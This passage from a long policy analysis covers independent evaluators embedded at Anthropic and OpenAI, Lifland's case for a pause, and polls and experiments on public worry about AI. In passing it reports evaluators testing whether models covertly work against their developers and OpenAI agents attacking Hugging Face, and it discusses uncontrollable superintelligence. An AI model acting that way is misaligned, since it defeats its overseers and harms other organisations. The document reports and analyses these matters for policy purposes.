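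Gyges's argument about METR's funders is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the centre from which METR emerged. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

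Ties like these give METR reasons to go easy on Anthropic, and since November there has been some evidence on whether it did.

### What METR published about Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

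Their access revealed something outsiders could not have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the research speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

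Although its team has friends at Anthropic, METR also publicly disagreed with the company about automated research, the subject Amodei had called his first concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This counts against Gyges's claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check, though one critical review does not show how METR would behave if its access were at stake.

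The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to accelerate AI would defeat the purpose of pacing, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its commercial secrets. Readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions, which is better than taking Anthropic's but does not let them judge for themselves.

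U.S. government bank examiners also keep their ratings of individual banks secret, and few people object, because the examiners can order a bank to change. METR can only publish, so each redaction reduces the one power it has.

### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and its own staff understand about its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into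 them.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but will choose what to look for.

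| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | Federal law |
| Scope | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records, for four months | Any of the bank's affairs |
| Publication | Yes, with no company veto | Two reports | Ratings stay confidential |
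| What the company can withhold from readers | Material it places in preset categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not applicable |
| Power to punish | None | None | Orders and fines |

OpenAI added a rule that Apollo cannot publish what the company's staff tell it in conversation, such as that a team skipped a safety check, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company a great deal of control over the evidence that embedded evaluators are best placed to collect.

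Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators and was glad that it had acted voluntarily, but he thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, seemed to him to be doing something close to contract work, because its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Companies can try to buy a whole evaluation organisation as well as hire evaluators one at a time, which was Karpf's worry.

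His question about who pays is hardest to answer for Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would fund the work directly and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither existed yet.

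Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year and hardly depends on Anthropic, but the people who work on a client's account can depend on it even when their firm does not. Enron's $52 million was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered enormously to the partners in Houston who worked on the account. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm but separated before Enron collapsed.) Mandatory access would not solve this problem if each developer could still hire its own evaluator.

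### Lifland's two disagreements with Amodei

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supported Amodei's requests for risk assessments, outside testing and mandatory evaluators, and also wanted the government to be able to block models. He expected bitter arguments over such decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature, but thought this "better than trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits".

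Lifland's first major disagreement with Amodei is about international coordination. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

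Much of this depends on how long alignment will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Suppose the United States is one year ahead. If safety researchers need an extra nine months, American companies can slow down by that much and stay ahead. If they need five years, slowing down unilaterally would put China four years ahead. Export controls on chips could lengthen the American lead, which is one reason Amodei wants them, but the lead would have to grow a great deal. Lifland may also overstate the difference, since Amodei never wrote that a domestic slowdown would be enough. Amodei's September plan included coordination with authoritarian governments, and in November he welcomed a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

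The second disagreement, about pausing, is sharper. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

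This plan partly addresses Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, because America could withdraw if the talks failed. But if America had a one-year lead and the talks took six months, it might lose half that lead before learning that they had failed, and a government that meant to race would have good reason to prolong them. Lifland would presumably accept that risk because he thinks superintelligence that nobody can control is worse, whichever country builds it.

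He also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. His group's model predicts that if developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved AI model in AI research, starting in January 2027, full automation of that research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout this period, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

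The delays are short because research continues during the wait, using models only a few months older. All these figures are the middle of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of events that have never happened. Still, a two-month delay falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said in September he hoped for before models reach critical levels. His proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait, though, and the figures do not include the effect of his vaguer request to moderate the pace of the whole industry.

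Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic. He considers the safety practices that Anthropic hopes others will copy "still woefully inadequate", and notes that a company could set an example from second place. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it came so quickly it would probably kill everyone. Someone who believes this would see an evaluator who can publish a redacted report as a very small precaution.

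Safety advocates and democratic critics could easily disagree about what to do. Greer wants affected communities to help decide the rules, and those communities might care more about police surveillance than about a pause. Lifland already knows which policy he wants. Both would give governments more power over the companies, but only Greer would be satisfied if a well-informed public then chose to continue AI development.

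### Who would have the expertise?

If developers don't make the decisions, people who usually know less about the technology will have to. The FAA, on which Amodei based his June proposal, has struggled with this problem for decades. It allows some employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. In March 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Earlier that month a Boeing 737 MAX had crashed in Ethiopia, the model's second crash in five months, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

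Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA about the flight-control software involved, and that the agency had delegated too much. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which of the manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf, and prohibited the companies from interfering with them. Congress did not end delegation, because the agency still needed the manufacturers' engineers.

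AI evaluation is less settled than aircraft certification. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that reviewers use inconsistent methods, so their results are hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. She also said, according to EconoTimes, that the software surrounding a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an agency that tests only the model may underestimate what a finished agent can do.

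Money would solve part of the problem. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty colleagues called in the journal *Science* for well-funded expert institutions to oversee AI. They noted that the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of about $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the FDA. Paying 200 government evaluators the $400,000 that Karpf saw advertised would cost $80 million a year, or about 0.12% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August. A fee on frontier developers could easily cover that. The usual federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, but Congress already lets bank regulators pay more, and it could let an AI regulator do the same.

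High salaries would not attract everyone, since some researchers want to build models or own shares in a company that builds them. Many of the best evaluators would probably have to come from the developers, as some bank examiners come from banks. That need not be a problem if they sell their shares first and cannot return immediately to a company they have overseen. Evaluators embedded in the companies could also learn skills that a public agency could later use.

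Legislators can also choose rules that take less expertise to enforce. Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research to blocking models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Inspectors would still have to catch companies disguising research as something else, but they could count chips and monitor their use without first settling how to measure safety. However, a cap would slow both careful and careless research.

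Governments have yet to decide who would choose, pay and protect embedded evaluators. Anthropic has already circulated a draft federal bill on AI safety, and it aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Karpf's objection applies to that proposal too, unless legislators also ask for drafts from people the evaluators would not be assessing.

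## Whether the public is alarmed, and whether that is panic

Sacks said in September that the reaction to AI "is becoming a panic". Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but worry is panic only if it leads to flight, rash action or rules out of proportion to the danger. Sociologists who have looked for panic in real emergencies have found little.

### What panic looks like

In the early 1950s Enrico Quarantelli worked on disaster studies for the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), which now polls Americans about AI with the Associated Press. In "The Nature and Conditions of Panic" (1954) he described panic as acute fear and a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people stop thinking about anyone else. Few disaster survivors had behaved like that. Most people look for their relatives, help strangers and leave in fairly good order. Later research has largely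 supported him. When planes hit the World Trade Center in 2001, about 99% of the people below the damaged floors got out, and many of them helped slower or injured colleagues down the stairs.

Quarantelli also found that people flee when they think there is a way out that may soon close. People who see no way out, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to. Nobody can flee from a danger to the whole human race, so if people don't flee from AI, that is only weak evidence that they are calm.

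Stanley Cohen described a slower process, the moral panic, in "Folk Devils and Moral Panics" (1972). In a moral panic, the press and officials exaggerate a threat, blame it on a particular group and respond out of proportion. Cohen applied the term to the reaction to scuffles between two groups of teenagers, the mods and the rockers, in the English seaside town of Clacton at Easter 1964. The teenagers did a few hundred pounds' worth of damage, but newspapers reported a day of terror, and politicians and magistrates demanded a crackdown. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later added that moral panics erupt suddenly and often fade just as fast.

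Officials can also be wrong about panic. In "Elites and Panic" (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in authority often expect the public to panic, and sometimes panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials believed wildly exaggerated rumours of violence, and the mayor moved police from rescuing people to stopping looters. Fear of causing panic can also stop people from speaking about a real danger, as it stopped the commentator QC.

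If the American public were panicking about AI, many people would presumably stop using it, rank it above almost every other problem and demand the most drastic measures proposed. Some might attack the people who build it. Public fear would also jump after each new warning and then subside. People who were merely concerned would keep using AI, want it tested or slowed down, and change their minds gradually. Polls can help check for most of these signs, but they cannot measure how dangerous AI is, so they cannot settle whether the public's fear is proportionate.

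### How worried Americans are

Max Roser, founder of the research site Our World in Data, compared five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways and found that more people gave negative answers than positive ones in all five (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). The table shows three of these surveys and two polls that followed Amodei's essay of 12 September. The later polls are from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

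| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May 2026; 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | Nearly 40% more harm, 9% more good |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
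| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | 64% too fast, about a quarter the right pace, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026; adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

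Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random. Many polls use online panels that anyone can join, and these can give badly wrong results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did.

Wording also changes the results. In early 2026, 49% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they opposed new data centres in their area, while 30% chose a neutral answer. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Opposition probably did not grow that much within a few weeks, so the available answers may account for much of the difference.

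Quinnipiac's 73% should be read carefully, because "could potentially threaten" is a low bar and a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may still be very concerned about it, given how bad it would be. Questions about likelihood get a much lower figure. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. That is still a very large number of people, but most of the Americans who worry about extinction evidently do not expect it.

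People worry more about immediate dangers than about human extinction. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, compared with 41% who were concerned that a technology would end the human race. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm on their own, 52% said humans and 33% said AI agents, even though Amodei had warned about rogue agents shortly before.

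Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in many other countries. Across 32 countries, Ipsos found in 2026 that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans considered AI's present effect on society negative and 10% positive, while most thought it mixed. Fear of losing control to AI extends beyond rich countries. GZERO Media (2026) described a June poll that covered Brazil, India, Nigeria and Vietnam as well as wealthy countries, in which many people said scenarios where AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety.

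### What people want done

Quinnipiac gave Americans four options for how US companies should develop AI. The largest group, 47%, chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The 30% go further than Amodei, who rejects a full stop, but they would still let development resume once safety could be evaluated, much as aviation regulators do when they ground an aircraft after a crash.

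The public's other demands are also fairly moderate. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August, 59% of Americans said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

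It is easy to support safety when a poll mentions no trade-off. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The features varied independently, so people who did not care about a feature would have chosen regulations with it about half the time. People chose safety-first regulations about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. They favored government authority over company authority, and international rules over national ones, by only about 3 points each.

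That preference for safety is clear but far from absolute. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Americans preferred government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Most of the developers' plans, however, would eventually need other countries to take part.

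Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether AI requires regulation at all. Support rose with age, education and income. It was also higher among people who knew more about AI, which counts against the idea that support for regulation comes from ignorance. Political ideology made no significant difference across the seven countries. In the United States, however, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Labow, although similar shares of both wanted the government to give high priority to human control.

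### Whether people act on their worry

People can be concerned about AI without ranking it high among the problems that matter to them. That ranking, called salience, was very low for AI in early summer. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2% thought extinction likely and included AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought it likely.

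Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter may choose the price of food instead because they think extinction is decades away or that no candidate would prevent it. Other pollsters let people rate as many issues as important as they like. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) noted that data centres had become prominent in major election races, so AI had probably become more salient to voters by then. Still, a public that leaves AI out of its main concerns a few months before an election is not panicking.

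People are not giving up AI either. In March, Quinnipiac reported that Americans were using it more even as their views of it worsened. The researchers at Rutgers found that 48% of daily users said they were worried, almost the same share as Americans overall. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Wealthy countries with many daily users also tended to fear more for the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

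Users may learn from experience how capable AI is, or people who follow the subject closely may both use AI more and read more warnings. Either way, people who use AI every day are unlikely to be panicking about the products they have now. Daily use is weaker evidence about fear of superintelligence, because cancelling a ChatGPT subscription makes no one safer from a future system that escapes human control, and many people need AI for their jobs.

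### Threats and violence

A few people have gone much further than worrying. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after police heard that a man once involved with the protest group Stop AI might attack its offices. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco home, injuring nobody. Later that morning police arrested a man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors alleged that he had a document that discussed the danger of human extinction from AI and advocated killing AI executives. The same month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers".

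If the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction was part of the motive for the attack on Altman's house. But academics and campaigners were predicting extinction long before AI companies did, and the allegation does not establish whose warnings the suspect believed. The note in Indianapolis suggests a local dispute and has no obvious connection with existential risk.

These attacks are serious, and Amodei had good reason to write in June that public concern must not turn into violence. But the attacks are very poor evidence about the public as a whole. If 38% of roughly 270 million American adults are very concerned about human survival, that is about 100 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. In the kind of moral panic Cohen described, hostility towards the people held responsible would be widespread. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who said they were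 angry about AI did rise, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But anger at an industry can be a reasonable response to its conduct, and most angry people vote or complain rather than turn to violence.

### Whether people trust the executives

No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they think the executives who ask for regulation are sincere. The nearest evidence is about trust in general, which is low. In September, 45% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said they had not much, and only 3% said they had a lot. Americans trust businesses in general little more. Semafor reports that 27% trust them to use AI responsibly.

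People who distrust executives can still believe their warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that most Americans in a Politico poll accepted AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac found that 73% are concerned about human survival and 74% have little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least about 47% of the public (73 + 74 − 100) must hold both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% both support independent safety standards and distrust AI leaders. Their view is close to Greer's, that the danger is real but the executives should not be the ones to deal with it.

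Studies differ on whether trust in AI companies affects support for regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked a representative sample of Americans about measures such as slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support these restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link in their seven countries between support for regulation and trust in either technology firms or government.

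The studies asked different questions, which may explain much of the difference in their results. Bullock and colleagues asked about restrictions that would cost AI companies a great deal. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI "requires regulation", and people who admire OpenAI can easily agree with that because OpenAI does too. The countries and years also differ. If the public wanted rules mainly because trusted executives had asked for them, people who trust the companies should be more supportive of regulation, but neither study found this. Both surveys took place before the calls of 2026, however, and Amodei's supporters may have changed their minds since.

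### Why the polls cannot show what caused the worry

Baker blamed Amodei for turning Americans against AI. A test of that claim would ideally start with questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the warnings of September 2026, but such questions are rare. Our World in Data (2026) looked for surveys that track attitudes to AI over time and found few. Two of them were recurring YouGov surveys, and neither includes a question about extinction. The table shows some shorter trends.

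| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Later survey followed the September warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 38% in 2022; 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 | No |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | Nearly 40% in May 2026 | No |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Gallup) | 73% in 2025 | 79% in May 2026 | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54% in April 2025 | 64% in March 2026 | No |
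| AI will do more harm than good in your daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | Yes |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 | Yes |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 | Yes |

Concern has mostly grown in steps or over years, which looks more like people changing their minds than a sudden fright. Quinnipiac's question about daily life offers the cleanest comparison, because the two polls were only six months apart. The result fell by 2 points, but chance alone could easily move it by 3 or 4 points if both polls had about 1,400 respondents, as the March one did. The September warnings therefore did not make Americans noticeably gloomier about AI in their own lives. They may have made Americans more afraid of extinction, which the question does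 not cover.

Some fears rose in the autumn. In the week after Trump called AI's risks a hoax, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered them very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, found in October that more Americans than before were worried that AI was moving too fast. But 71% had already said it was moving too fast in a different poll in May, four months before Amodei's essay, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

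Fear of extinction has not steadily grown since the first warnings either. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 American adults who answered YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In November of that year, after the extinction statement, YouGov put the figure at 43%. A survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. People sign up for YouGov's panel, so the exact levels may be wrong, but a panel with the same bias each time can still show a change. If each warning from a developer added to the public's fear, the figure should not have fallen over those 20 months.

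The warnings alone also don't easily explain the split between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups could read what Amodei and Altman wrote, but only liberals became more worried. Perhaps conservatives discounted the warnings because Trump did, or liberals grew more suspicious of an industry they associated with his administration. In either case, politics had a large effect on how people responded.

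The bigger difficulty is that so much happened at once. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, many people feared for their jobs, and towns were fighting over data centres throughout the year. If concern rose by 10 points over a few months in which all of this happened and executives also issued warnings, we could not tell from the poll how much each possible cause contributed.

The causes are also hard to separate. The attack on Hugging Face could have frightened the public through the news and also helped prompt Amodei's September essay. Concern would then rise soon after the essay even if nobody had read it.

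The sharpest increases Park found were in the shares of Americans who expect AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years, and young adults drove both. The executives' September warnings mostly concerned other risks. Baker's claim about data centres also looks weak, because people who opposed them in Quinnipiac's March poll mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, which they could worry about without having heard of Amodei. But people do not always know why they dislike something, and Amodei had published his January essay before that poll.

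Researchers could separate some of these causes with better data. They could compare towns that face a new data centre with similar towns that do not, or workers in threatened occupations with workers in safer ones. They cannot easily isolate the effect of the executives' warnings, because these reached the whole country at once and left no comparable group of Americans who had not heard them.

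## What experiments show about the effect of warnings

Pollsters could not find a group of Americans whom the September warnings had not reached, but experimenters can create a comparison group. They recruit a few thousand people, randomly assign some of them to read a warning, and then ask everyone the same questions.

Choosing at random who reads a warning makes the comparison between readers and non-readers fair. People who choose to read about AI risk may already be more anxious, better educated or more hostile to technology companies than people who don't, and any of these differences could explain why they worry more. Dividing a large number of people at random produces two groups with nearly the same average age, politics and temperament, which are also alike in traits that nobody thought to measure. If the group that read the warning then worries more, the warning is very probably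 the reason.

Luck can still produce a small difference between the two groups' averages, typically about s√(2/n), where s is how far individual answers typically lie from the average and n is the number of people in each group. On a five-point scale, s might be 1.2, so with 1,000 people in each group, luck would typically produce a difference of about 0.05 points. Researchers usually take a difference of about twice that, 0.1 points, as evidence of a real effect.

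### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test the distraction hypothesis. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions before collecting any data so that they could not quietly change them afterwards.

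One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential risk. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the style would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

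| Rating | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
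| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 predictions, and even if all of them were wrong, three or four would probably have passed that test by luck.

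The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. On the ten-point scale, the rise was 3% of the scale's length instead of 6%, and could be due to chance. The effect is probably real but small, and its size depends on how researchers ask the question.

If warnings about extinction distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but in February they rose. In June they rose slightly on every measure, though never by enough to rule out chance. In May, however, participants who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to matter less, with ratings 0.42 lower. The adjusted p-value for that result is so close to 0.05 that it isn't a good reason on its own to dismiss the finding.

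A better reason for doubt is that the fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. The unadjusted p-value in June was 0.45, which implies that the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, but not with a fall of 0.42. But half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so an effect on Britons remains possible. The paper's title is a little firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as no consistent evidence of distraction.

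Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. Even after reading headlines about extinction, they considered AI more capable of causing bias, misinformation and job losses than of causing a catastrophe, and thought these harms were more likely.

### Attention in legislatures and newsrooms

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction among individual readers, but we can learn much less from them about legislators, funders and editors, whose limited time and money were the critics' main concern. A survey participant can give the maximum rating to both extinction and biased hiring software, while a legislature with one free week for AI has to choose. Similarly, if a foundation has $10 million for work on AI and moves $4 million of it to existential risk, only $6 million is left for everything else, even if its directors are as worried about bias as ever.

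In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent randomly chosen New Mexico legislators poll results from their own districts about a spending proposal. Those legislators were more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wanted. Researchers could test warnings about AI in a similar way, by sending a briefing on existential risk to a random half of a legislature and counting how many bills on immediate harms each half later sponsored.

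Five headlines are also only a small amount of exposure. The extinction statement had been in the news around the world in 2023, so even the control group had probably heard some warnings already, and the experiments measured the effect of adding a few more. The effect of years of warnings could be larger, or smaller if people stop listening.

### From worry to action

People who come to see AI as more dangerous may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would lead Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. All four want to mobilise the public on AI risk. Two work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to do this, and the other two at the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

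An October 2025 experiment tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well and were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes, behind inequality and mental health, and was last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, in fourth place.

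This method produces a ranking, so some theme has to finish last even if all 18 messages would work. There was also no control group that saw no message, so we cannot tell whether any of them would lead more people to sign petitions. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore rank first without leading many people to call Congress.

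Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of existential risk did badly because people become defensive when reminded of death and dismiss the message. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. This explanation also fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since the views of people who read the headlines about extinction moved towards the warning. Perhaps people accept that a catastrophe is possible but feel it is too remote to do anything about. That would also explain why so few of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI among their most important issues.

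If developers hoped to frighten the public into demanding laws, existential risk seems to have been the weakest theme available. The test included no legislators, however, so the theme might still be good for persuading them directly.

### An evening at Harvard

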